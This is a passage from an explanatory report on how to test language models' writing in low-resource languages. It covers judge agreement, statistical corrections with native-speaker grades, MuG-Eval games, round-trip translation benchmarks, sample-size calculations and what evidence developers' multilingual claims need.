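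Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one English sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

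The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. On another set, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. A tester would need human labels to know which member was best.

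Even varied judges make some of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Judges may share even more errors in a language such as Yoruba, because they have learned from much of the same limited text.

### Giving the judge English to compare with

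A judge needs to know less when it has a reference answer, because it can check whether the answer it is grading says the same thing. Doddapaneni and colleagues trained judges with and without English references, and the average kappa was 0.73 with them and 0.66 without. They tested references in the answer's own language only for French, where the kappa was 0.73, compared with 0.75 for English references. Testers may therefore not need to commission references in every language.

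The benefit of giving the judge a reference answer may be smaller in practice. GPT-4o had the reference when it wrote the answers in RECON, so those answers are probably easier to compare with the reference than answers a model writes without seeing it. Judges also sometimes ignored the reference and solved reasoning or maths problems themselves. Their solutions were usually right in German and French but often wrong in languages with less data.

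A tester can instead translate the answer into English before grading it. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B gave translated answers and the originals similar scores in languages with more data, but somewhat different scores in Zulu. Without human ratings, this doesn't show which Zulu scores were better. In the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, the prompt asking the judge to translate first gave the lowest average agreement with people among the four prompts in the table. A separate, stronger translation system might do better.

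Both methods mainly help the judge assess content. If a model writes "Asun Helsingistä", with the wrong case ending, a translator may reasonably render it as "I live in Helsinki", which hides the error and any awkward phrasing from the judge. An English reference leaves the Finnish visible but doesn't show the judge how a Finn would have put it.

### Correcting the score with native speakers' grades

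If native speakers grade some of the texts that the judge has graded, the tester can estimate the judge's sensitivity s and specificity r. Solving the earlier pass-rate formula for the true share of good texts, q, gives:

q = (observed pass rate + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

In the earlier invented example, the judge passed 78% of the texts, with s = 0.90 and r = 0.40. The corrected share is (0.78 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.30 = 60%, which is the true share. The rates have to come from the same language as the texts. Using the judge's English rates, 0.95 and 0.90, would give 80%.

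Dividing by s + r − 1 also magnifies the sampling error. If the judge grades 1,000 texts, the 95% margin of error on the 78% is about 2.6 points. Dividing by 0.30 raises this to about 8.6 points. It is easy to reduce this error by having the judge grade more texts, but that doesn't reduce the uncertainty in s and r, which depends on how many texts people have graded.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the total uncertainty. If the judge grades so many texts that its own sampling error disappears, the variance of the corrected share is:

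[(1 − q)² · r(1 − r) / m₀ + q² · s(1 − s) / m₁] / (s + r − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good texts that people have graded. The table gives the 95% margins for the two invented judges, in percentage points, if people grade 200 texts in total, with the same proportions of bad and good texts as the full set.

| Use of the 200 human grades | Weak judge, 60% of texts good | Strong judge, 80% of texts good |
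|---|---|---|
| Ignore the judge and average the human grades | ±6.8 | ±5.5 |
| Correct the judge with the formula for q | ±17.9 | ±3.9 |
| Combine both with PPI++ | ±6.3 | ±3.2 |

With the weak judge, the correction would need about 1,400 human grades to be as precise as 200 human grades used alone. PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also tests, starts from the human grades and adjusts how much weight the judge gets. In this example, it reduces the number of human grades needed by about 13% with the weak judge and about two-thirds with the strong one.

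The correction for q may have an advantage when testing several models, because a tester can reuse s and r, but only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every model's texts. Ten models would then need 1,400 grades in total, rather than the 2,000 needed to grade 200 texts from each. PPI++ needs new human grades for each model.

Lee and colleagues' results imply that a judge equally good at passing good texts and rejecting bad ones must be right at least about 85% of the time on each before the correction can beat human grades alone. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier test. Kohli also cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Testers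 in low-resource languages often have only such judges.

### Where people have checked the remedies

The evidence from human ratings covers few languages.

| Remedy | What comparison with people has shown | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | a professional role helps most judges a little; the effect of translated instructions depends on the judge | 11 African languages, translations only |
| Training with English references | Hercule agreed with speakers more closely than GPT-4o in three of four languages | Bengali, Hindi, Telugu, Urdu |
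| Combining judges | a panel hardly beat its best member, or did worse | English |

The correction is arithmetic and works in any language if native speakers grade enough texts. The ratings behind the first two rows are for overall quality, so a judge could have matched them more closely by assessing content better, without getting any better at recognising natural prose.

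## Can writing be tested without a judge who knows the language?

Writing can be tested indirectly when a tester has no reliable judge for a language and few native speakers to correct one. The model writes a text in the language, and the tester checks whether a reader can recover its content. For example, if a second model can rebuild a computer program from a Swahili description, the description must have contained most of the necessary information, and nobody has to grade the Swahili.

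### Two copies of a model in conversation

*MuG-Eval* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) has three tasks based on this idea. In each, two copies of the same model have different information, and one has to write to the other in the language being tested.

In **Easy Twenty Questions**, one copy of the model, the answerer, gets a hidden word, such as the Swahili *embe* ("mango"). Another copy, the questioner, gets a list of 100 Swahili words and may ask up to 20 yes/no questions in Swahili. The answerer may reply only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", in English. The questioner then writes its guess in double brackets, and a program checks whether it matches the hidden word exactly. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

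**MCQ Conversation** splits a Belebele item between the two copies. The answerer sees the passage, while the questioner sees the question and its four options. The questioner may ask up to ten yes/no questions before choosing an option. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

In **Code Reconstruction**, one copy of the model is given a short Python function and describes it in the target language. The other copy gets this description and the function's opening line, and tries to recreate the function. A program then checks whether the new version passes all the tests that come with the original. To stop the first copy from passing on the code itself, an attempt also fails if the description contains more than 20 consecutive characters of the original code.

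An attempt also fails if the questions or the description are in the wrong language. Song and colleagues check this with GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text. They say their method supports 2,102 languages because GlotLID can recognise that many, but they tested only 30. Code Reconstruction is the easiest task to extend to more languages because it needs no translated material. Twenty Questions needs a word list, which they made with Google Translate, and MCQ Conversation needs passages.

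The table shows success rates in percent for five of the eight models tested. The first number is for English and the second is the average for ten low-resource languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic.

| Model | Twenty Questions | MCQ Conversation | Code Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.7 / 44.8 | 85.6 / 58.8 | 88.4 / 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.4 / 44.1 | 86.2 / 57.1 | 89.0 / 81.7 |
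| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.1 / 11.0 | 80.3 / 36.6 | 84.8 / 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.6 / 16.9 | 81.3 / 45.1 | 75.6 / 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 / 5.0 | 44.2 / 23.1 | 51.8 / 13.6 |

All three tasks require reasoning as well as language, so the English score is a useful baseline. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were almost equally good at Twenty Questions in English, but GPT-4o won four times as many games in the low-resource languages, a difference probably due to language. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much weaker than GPT-4o at the English game but did about as well in the low-resource languages, so it may be better than GPT-4o at those languages but worse at guessing games.

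Song and colleagues defend the tasks by noting that, across all models and languages, scores on each one correlated at above 0.75 with Belebele, Global-MMLU and MultiQ, a set of simple open questions that a model judge marks. This is weak evidence about writing, because almost any two tests would correlate across such different models and languages. Belebele and Global-MMLU are also multiple-choice tests, so a high correlation with them can't show that the new tasks measure something that multiple choice misses.

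Song and colleagues annotated 160 of GPT-4o's games, half in English and half in Korean. Most failures in Twenty Questions came from the questioner, which typically guessed too early or asked questions that ruled out too few words. In MCQ Conversation, most came from the answerer, which drew a wrong conclusion from the passage. Since the answerer writes only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" in English, a low score on this task may reflect a model's reading more than its writing.

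Even the questioner's mistakes may have little to do with language. In one Korean conversation, the question was when to visit a waterfall for an open view. The model acting as questioner asked in clear Korean whether November to March was a suitable time to visit, but it didn't mention the view. The answerer said yes, although the volume of water hides the falls in those months.

### Translating there and back

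In **round-trip translation**, a model translates an English text into another language, then translates the result back into English without seeing the original. A judge needs only English to compare the two English versions, and nobody has to write a reference translation.

The table shows three possible round-trip translations through Finnish. The translations are invented, but the first sentence is shortened from a sample item by Burkert and colleagues.

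| English original | Finnish translation | Back in English | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The composer scored the film. | Säveltäjä pisteytti elokuvan. | The composer rated the film. | error caught |
| The composer scored the film. | Säveltäjä pisteytti elokuvan. | The composer scored the film. | error missed |
| She dismissed his concerns. | Hän torjui hänen huolensa. | He dismissed her concerns. | false alarm |

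In the first sentence, "scored" means that the composer wrote the film's music, but the Finnish verb *pisteytti* means "gave points to". If the model translates that verb back into English as "scored", the two errors cancel and the comparison misses the mistake, though a different English verb could reveal it. The Finnish in the last row is correct, but *hän* means both "he" and "she", so the model can only guess who dismissed whose concerns.

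The correlation of 0.94 with user ratings, based on only six entries, came from round trips through a single language. Skorobogat and colleagues made the trips longer in their benchmark, Lost in Translation (LiT). LiT has 200 English texts. A fifth are academic abstracts, a fifth are informal, and the rest depend on features such as implied meaning and politeness. A model translates each text through eight different sequences of four languages and back into English, which makes 1,600 round trips. One sequence is Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and another is Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic.

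A model judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, then lists the errors in the final English text. It follows MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme from professional translation that deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. A text needs at least 80 out of 100 to pass, so a single critical error fails it. A text with many errors can score below zero.

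| Model | High-resource sequences | Medium-resource sequences | Low-resource sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 89.9 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 88.9 | 85.1 | 43.7 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 88.5 | 84.5 | 26.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.6 | 84.2 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84.6 | 72.9 | −3.7 |

The best open models averaged above 88 on the high-resource sequences, but none reached 50 on the low-resource ones. Only Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, did reasonably well on both.

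These scores can't support a claim about a particular language. Gemma 4 31B scored 74.8 on the African sequence but 3.5 on the South American one, which goes through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Quechua, Guarani or both may have caused the low score. Errors also build up over five translations. If each translation had a 90% chance of avoiding a critical error, only 59% of the texts would avoid one in all five (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Skorobogat and colleagues chose this design to make the test hard, and they acknowledge that it obscures how well a model handles each language.

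*M-GATE* goes through one language at a time. On its 50 hardest sentences, all models together averaged 0.88 for German, 0.74 for Maltese, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian, on a scale from 0 to 1. A language's score correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. Maltese scored much higher than its tiny share would predict, perhaps because it is an official EU language and good translations into it are plentiful.

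While choosing the sentences, Burkert and colleagues found that strong models rarely lost numbers, handled most idioms well and kept conditionals intact. The detail they lost most consistently was who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". Because the same model translates in both directions, a low score could mean either that it wrote bad Quechua or that it misread good Quechua.

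### Checks that a program can run

A program can directly check some simple properties of a text, the most basic being its language. Round-trip translation tests need this check too, because a model that left a sentence in English would get it back unchanged.

Language identification is less reliable for short texts. In Twenty Questions, GlotLID identified only 96.5% of the models' English questions as English, although all these models can write English. The figure for low-resource languages was 93.6%, so a good part of the apparent errors may be GlotLID's mistakes rather than the models'. In Code Reconstruction, where the texts are longer, GlotLID identified 99.6% of the English descriptions correctly. A text correctly identified as Swahili can still be full of grammatical errors, because the result shows only that it looks more like Swahili than like any other language.

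**Verifiable instructions** are requests that a program can check, such as to use a certain word three times, stay under a certain length or format the reply as a list. The best-known set, IFEval, has 541 English prompts. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) describes a Finnish version translated with DeepL. That version leaves out the 31 prompts that ask for a reply in a language other than English, because the model being tested knew only Finnish and English.

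Such rules don't always work in other languages. A search for a required Finnish word can miss the form the sentence needs, such as *Helsingissä* instead of *Helsinki*. An instruction to write in capital letters makes no sense in Hindi, and a word limit is hard to apply in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words.

Several groups have therefore adapted the prompts or written new ones. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) added instructions specific to French, Japanese and Spanish, and found that the results of eight models varied widely with the language and the type of instruction. *IndicIFEval* (2026) covers 14 Indic languages, and native speakers checked its translated prompts. *MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 1,667 tasks in 23 languages, but a model scores some of them, so those scores may again depend on how well the judge knows the language. According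 to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), most tests of this kind still centre on English.

These tests show whether a model understood an instruction and followed it, but they hardly test the quality of its writing. If the instruction is to use a certain word three times, a 100-word reply that does so passes even if the other 97 words make no sense together.

Problems with exact answers, like the maths questions in MGSM, require even less writing, because a model can do all the reasoning in English. A language check would ensure that the explanation is in Swahili, but not that it is well written.

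### How poor writing can pass

Suppose the questioner in a Swahili game of Twenty Questions asks "Je, kitu huyu ni tunda?" ("Is this thing a fruit?"). *Huyu* ("this") is used with people and animals, and the correct form here is *hiki*. A Swahili speaker would notice the mistake at once, but the answerer says "Yes" either way, so the mistake doesn't affect the game.

Two copies of one model may also share a misunderstanding. If the model has learned a wrong meaning for a Swahili word, both the questioner and the answerer will give it that meaning. They can then win a game they would have lost if a Swahili speaker had played either role. Using a different model as the answerer would make this less likely, but a capable reader will still understand text with bad grammar.

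Song and colleagues accept much of this, writing that their framework measures "whether communication succeeds, but not how well it succeeds", and that people have yet to check the results broadly across the 30 languages. In the annotated English and Korean games, GPT-4o seldom won by luck, but models write both languages fairly well. The risk of shared errors is greatest in languages like Igbo and Somali, where nobody annotated the games.

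The main objection to round trips is much older than language models. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, tested them on free online translation systems and found that they predicted a system's quality poorly. Skorobogat and colleagues reply that early systems could do well by copying words, but that modern ones don't have this flaw. Burkert and colleagues concede that errors can still cancel, but cite later research in which round-trip quality correlated with people's ratings of the one-way translation. Occasional cancelled errors also matter less when a test averages over many sentences, unless errors cancel more often for some models than for others.

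To test the objection, Skorobogat and colleagues wrote 60 more texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and other traditional difficulties. Models ranked in nearly the same order on these as on LiT (the rank correlation was 0.95), so the ranking is stable. But both scores come from round trips, so if a model's errors tend to cancel, they could cancel in both sets. Only someone who reads the translations in between can tell how often this happens.

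LiT includes seven models both with and without long reasoning. With reasoning, the share of texts that passed rose by 5 to 17 percentage points for five of them and fell by about one point for the other two. This fits poorly with the paper's summary, which says that reasoning "often hurts translation quality". The higher scores may well reflect better translations. But users didn't prefer the reasoning versions of the models that Skorobogat and colleagues compared on LMArena, so readers may not notice a gain on LiT.

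Naturalness is the hardest quality for a round trip to detect. Another sample item from *M-GATE* is "It's raining cats and dogs, so the game is off". A Finn would say *sataa kaatamalla* ("it's raining by pouring"), which might be translated back as "it's pouring". The judges in *M-GATE* have instructions to accept such a paraphrase, so this translation would get full marks. But the word-for-word *sataa kissoja ja koiria*, which is not a Finnish idiom, could be translated back as the original English and get full marks too. A judge that compared the wording more strictly would give the worse Finnish a higher score.

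Skorobogat and colleagues argue that translating a text back into English doesn't remove awkward phrasing. In the examples they read, strong models often kept it because the prompt asks for a faithful translation. This could help the judge detect phrasing that is awkward in any language, but not phrasing copied from English, which sounds normal once it is translated back. The linguists who checked the judges in *M-GATE* also saw only the English, so the good agreement between them isn't evidence that the judges can detect such faults.

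The grammar results support the same conclusion. Across the models in *M-GATE*, round-trip scores and scores for spotting grammatical errors correlated at only 0.56, and Mistral's models were among the weakest translators but in the upper half on grammar. Models can find ordinary errors when prompted to look for them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, on errors that linguists had not selected for difficulty. A round trip includes no such prompt, and a model translating a sentence with a wrong ending should still recover the intended meaning.

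A high single-language round-trip score in Maltese is therefore good evidence that the model can carry the content of an English sentence into Maltese and back. A developer would still need people who read Maltese to support a claim that the model writes it well.

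## What do developers report, and what evidence would support their claims?

When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a page of headline results and a longer system card that describes how it tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, of which about two are on multilingual performance. That section covers two multiple-choice tests, Global-MMLU and MILU (a set of exam questions in Indian languages). Another test in the card, SWE-bench Multilingual, covers programming languages rather than human ones.

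Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic writes that Claude typically responds "in the same language as the user's input" and that "Output quality varies by language". These statements are plausible, but neither exam tests them.

Launch pages give even less space to languages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has sections on coding, cybersecurity and science, but none on languages. *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch page that OpenAI also publishes in Swahili, opens with results in advanced maths, abstract puzzles and hacking.

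The Swahili text of that page is a small example of what such tests miss. It describes Astra as the most intelligent model in the world and the most *unaolingana*. This presumably translates "aligned", meaning that the model acts as people intend, but the Swahili would more naturally mean "matching" or "equal". A Swahili speaker would probably find the word confusing, and OpenAI could not have discovered the problem from a maths score.

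### What developers of open models have reported

Kreutzer and colleagues checked 14 releases of open multilingual models, up to early 2025, for results on public tests in which the model writes something. The three most popular tests were all closed tasks: FLORES-200 (translation), MGSM (maths) and XLSum (summaries of BBC news). Eleven releases reported FLORES-200 results, but only six reported results on any of the chat or open-ended tests the paper listed.

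Developers also often test a model in fewer languages than they say it supports. The table shows some of the counts. A dash means the release had no result of that kind.

| Model | Languages supported | Tested on translation (FLORES-200) | Tested on maths (MGSM) | Tested on chat or open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 | – | 7 | – |
| SEA-LION | 13 | 4 | – | 6 |
| Aya Expanse | 23 | 22 | 7 | 23 |
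| EuroLLM | 35 | 34 | – | – |
| Salamandra | 35 | 3 | 5 | – |
| EMMA-500 | 546 | 199 | 10 | 240 |

EMMA-500 seems to have the best evidence about writing, with results in 240 languages from a test called PolyWrite. The test uses self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's own texts resemble one another. It rewards variety, so a model could score well by writing different nonsense each time.

Developers can report results only on tests that exist, and most multilingual tests don't involve writing. Wu and colleagues sorted 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that had multilingual test sets. In 66.5% of them, the system only had to choose a label or an answer. In 23.5% it had to generate text, and 10% had both kinds of task. The researchers left out translation datasets, so the true share of generation tasks is higher, but translation is weak evidence of how a model writes without a source text.

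Scores on some popular tests track people's preferences. Wu and colleagues found that models' scores had correlations with human judgments of 0.70 to 0.85 for MGSM, a maths test, and ARC, a science test, but only 0.11 to 0.30 for XQuAD, a reading test. For Chinese, the correlation was 0.68 for a locally written exam, and 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated ones. A developer could cite these figures to defend reporting maths scores. However, this kind of correlation disappeared when Skorobogat and colleagues compared models of similar strength.

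### Matching claims to evidence

Each claim in the next table needs different evidence. The middle column gives the minimum evidence that would support the claim for a language X, and the last column gives a common substitute that wouldn't support it.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | Common substitute |
|---|---|---|
| "Answers exam questions in X" | a score on local exams or checked translations in X, with the prompt and scoring method | an average over many languages, or a score on unchecked machine translations |
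| "Replies in X when addressed in X" | a language check on full replies to about 300 everyday prompts in X | correct final answers to maths problems in X |
| "Writes fluent X" | native speakers' ratings of open-ended replies, or a judge that agrees with such ratings in X | an exam score, a round-trip score, or a judge checked only in English |
| "Is as good in X as in English" | ratings in both languages on comparable prompts, with a gap that is reliably smaller than a stated limit | equal scores from an unchecked judge, or a small test that finds no significant difference |
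| "Supports 100 languages" | a result for each of the 100, for a named ability and with a stated minimum | a list of languages, or results in 10 of them |

The number of prompts in the second row, 300, comes from a statistical rule of thumb. If something never happens in n trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n. So a model that never uses the wrong language in 300 replies probably makes that mistake less than 1% of the time. The prompts should ask for replies of at least a few sentences, because language identification is less reliable on short texts.

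The claim that a model does as well in another language as in English is the hardest to support. A small test may find no significant difference even if there is one. If 80% of a model's replies really are acceptable in both languages, the developer would need about 1,000 replies in each language for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 5 percentage points.

Human ratings don't fully solve the problem either, because different people rate each language and one group may be stricter. To address this, raters can grade human-written texts alongside the model's, as Lorandi and Belz did for Irish, Welsh and Maltese. If the model scores 0.2 points below human writers in English and 1.2 points below them in Swahili, strict Swahili raters are a less likely explanation for the larger gap, since they would probably have marked down the human texts too.

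"Supports" is the vaguest word in the table because it could mean that the training data included some text in the language, that the model can answer exam questions in it, or that native speakers like the model's writing. A developer can make the claim checkable by naming an ability and a minimum score, for example "scores at least 60% on Belebele in each of these 100 languages".

### How many prompts a comparison needs

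Suppose native speakers would accept 80% of one model's Swahili replies and 75% of another's. The number of replies needed per model to detect the difference is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.75, n is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 prompts per language. Most public multilingual tests of generation have fewer than half that many.

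| Replies per model | Chance that the better model comes out significantly ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13% |
| 250 | 27% |
| 500 | 47% |
| 1,090 | 80% |

The formula treats the two sets of replies as unrelated. If both models answer the same prompts, a tester can compare them prompt by prompt, which often requires fewer prompts. For example, if only the first model gives an acceptable reply to 10% of the prompts, only the second does so for another 5%, and they do equally well on the rest, about 460 prompts are enough.

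A weak judge has the opposite effect. The hypothetical judge from earlier, which passes 90% of good texts and rejects only 40% of bad ones, would shrink the 5-point difference to 1.5 points. The tester would then need about 9,700 replies per model.

Kreutzer and colleagues found that one model's lead over another varied widely by language. They compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B on the 500 prompts of mArenaHard in 23 languages, with GPT-4o choosing the better reply. A model's lead is the share of prompts it wins minus the share it loses, so 0 is a draw and 1 is a win on every prompt. Aya Expanse led by 0.49 on average, but its lead ranged from −0.21 in English to 0.93 in Hebrew.

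A few prompts were enough to show which model GPT-4o preferred in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese. If there are no ties and the models are nearly level, the 95% margin of error on the lead is about 1.96/√n, or 0.11 with 300 prompts and 0.09 with 500. A Chinese lead smaller than this margin could be chance. The Hebrew lead is certainly not chance, but it shows only that GPT-4o nearly always preferred Aya Expanse's Hebrew to Qwen's, which doesn't mean that Aya Expanse writes good Hebrew.

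Testing many languages also produces false alarms. If two models were equally good in all 23 languages and a developer ran a separate test in each at the 95% level, the chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference would be about 69% (1 − 0.95²³). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. Each language then needs stronger evidence, and therefore more prompts.

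As with chrF, readers may not notice a statistically significant difference. In 2024, between 27% and 43% of Chatbot Arena comparisons ended in a tie, depending on the language. Across the six most common languages, the average share of ties rose from 29% in 2023 to 40% in 2024, probably because the competing models had become closer in quality.

### Settings that change the winner

Adding more prompts doesn't correct for a set-up that favours one model. Kreutzer and colleagues ran both models at a **temperature** of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1.0 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. They noticed afterwards that the high temperature had made Qwen perform worse, so they repeated the test in some languages. The table gives Aya Expanse's lead at each temperature.

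| Language | 0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Persian | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Japanese | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.19 |

In Japanese and Portuguese, changing the temperature changed which model won. The range from −0.21 to 0.93 comes from the temperature that favored Aya Expanse, so it shows how much results can vary between languages better than it shows how the two models compare. Three of the five researchers work at Cohere, which makes Aya Expanse, and they published the correction themselves. Readers of an ordinary launch page could not find such an effect unless the developer gave the temperature.

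Translated prompts can also favour one model. To test this, Kreutzer and colleagues took 250 human-written prompts in each of five languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish) and machine-translated them into another language and back. This kept their meaning roughly the same but introduced the flaws of machine translation. GPT-4o then compared Aya Expanse 8B's replies with Gemma 2 9B's on both the original and the translated prompts.

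Aya Expanse's average lead was 0.18 with the original prompts. It rose to 0.32 when a larger Aya Expanse model did the translating, but only to between 0.20 and 0.26 with three other translators. In Chinese, Gemma led by 0.21 on the original prompts, a difference the researchers report as not significant. With the Aya translations, Aya Expanse had a significant lead of 0.20.

The researchers suspect that Aya Expanse handles translated prompts better because it was trained on many of them. The effect is modest with a good translator, and the study covers only five languages. But six of the seven open-ended tests they list use machine-translated prompts, some with human corrections. These include mArenaHard, so translation may also have contributed to Aya Expanse's lead over Qwen.

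### What an average hides

Suppose one model scores 90% in 16 languages and 40% in four, while another scores 80% in all 20. Both average 80%. If a developer reports only the average, speakers of those four languages can't tell that the first model scores much lower in their language.

Rankings can change in the same way. Kreutzer and colleagues took results from a leaderboard for 21 European languages and ranked models by their average scores on a maths test and on MMLU. They did this first for all the languages, then for languages grouped by number of native speakers.

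| Languages | Qwen2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-Nemo 12B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th |
| More than 50 million speakers | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th |
| 10 to 50 million | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | 4th |
| Fewer than 10 million | 1st | 4th | 2nd | 3rd |

Someone choosing a model for Estonian or Latvian from the overall ranking would prefer Mixtral to Mistral-Nemo, although Mistral-Nemo did better in the smaller languages. Qwen2-7B's first place also depends on averaging the two tests. On MMLU alone, it came fourth in the smallest languages, and Mistral-Nemo came first.

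Averaging over different kinds of prompt also hides differences. In English, German, French and Chinese, Aya Expanse beat Qwen on prompts about food and music, while Qwen won on maths and puzzles and tended to win on long prompts. A company that wants help with long technical documents could therefore do better with Qwen, even though Qwen lost overall.

The result also depends on which languages go into the average. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* found that 19 of the 33 studies it examined included at least one language from Joshi and colleagues' resource classes 0 to 3. Only 13 included a language from classes 0 to 2, which exclude class 3 languages such as Indonesian and Thai. None of the studies covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only languages from sub-Saharan Africa were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

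A score for "low-resource languages" may describe a model's ability in Indonesian and Thai much better than its ability in Quechua or Fijian. Going by the results in *M-GATE*, models would look far better on a test that used Maltese to represent small languages than on one that used Quechua.

### Two checklists

Kreutzer and colleagues end their paper with a checklist of 23 questions for anyone who evaluates a multilingual model. Several concern the prompts, such as whether people wrote or edited them and how good any translations are. Others cover whether the metrics suit every language, whether the tests have enough statistical power and whether the report gives a score for each language and task. The largest group concerns whether others can repeat the work, which requires the exact prompts, model versions, settings, outputs and the score for each prompt.

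*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a checklist for studies that use a model judge. It covers whether the researchers checked the judge in every language in which they used it and made clear where they hadn't. It also covers whether they tried more than one judge, whether a simpler metric would have worked as well and whether people rated at least some of the texts in each language. Researchers should also describe how they chose the raters and disclose any conflicts of interest.

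The two lists complement each other. Kreutzer and colleagues ask more about statistics and openness, but their only question about human ratings is whether the developer has released any. The second list is much stricter about human ratings but covers sample size less. Neither sets a pass mark, so a developer could answer every question honestly, often with "no", and still advertise support for 100 languages. Honest answers would at least show buyers which of those languages the developer had tested.

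### If there aren't enough native raters

Developers can object that native speakers are hard to find and pay for in every language, but the objection is stronger about finding them than about paying them. If two people each read 200 replies at three minutes per reply, one language takes 20 hours. A hundred languages take 2,000 hours, or $60,000 at $30 an hour, not counting recruitment and training. A company that trains leading models can easily afford that, though it is a lot for a university group.

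Finding raters is harder, because some languages have few speakers who are online, used to reading the language and free to do the work. Ratings from whoever is available may be of little use, as happened with Maasai at WMT25, where the raters hardly agreed with each other.

A developer can test in stages. The first stage covers every language and needs no new ratings. It uses exam questions where good ones exist, a check that the model replies in the right language, and round-trip translation. If a model scores close to chance on a reading test in some language, or loses the content in most round trips, it almost certainly can't write that language well. The developer can then drop the language from the list without paying anyone to read the replies.

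In the second stage, native speakers grade about 200 replies per language, first in the languages with the most users and then in a random selection of the others. The selection has to be random because raters are easiest to find in languages with plenty of text online, and models tend to write best in those languages too. Suppose 80 languages remain and the developer tests 20 of them at random. If the model writes acceptably in all 20, it probably does so in at least 71 of the 80, because if it wrote poorly in ten or more, the chance that the sample would miss them all would be below 5%. This result supports a claim about the 80 languages as a group, but it doesn't identify the ones in which the model may still write poorly.

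If 80% of the replies are acceptable, 200 grades give a margin of error of about 5.5 points. That is precise enough to tell a language the model writes acceptably from one it writes badly, but not to distinguish between two good models.

The same grades also show in which languages a model judge agrees with native speakers. In those languages, developers can use the judge to test later versions of the model, as long as native speakers grade a new sample from time to time, because a new model may make different kinds of mistakes. In the other languages, native speakers still have to grade the model's writing.

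For languages without suitable raters, the developer can publish the prompts and replies so that speakers can assess them later. Until then, the developer can report results from the first stage, such as "answers reading questions in Fijian", but has no basis for advertising the model as fluent in Fijian.
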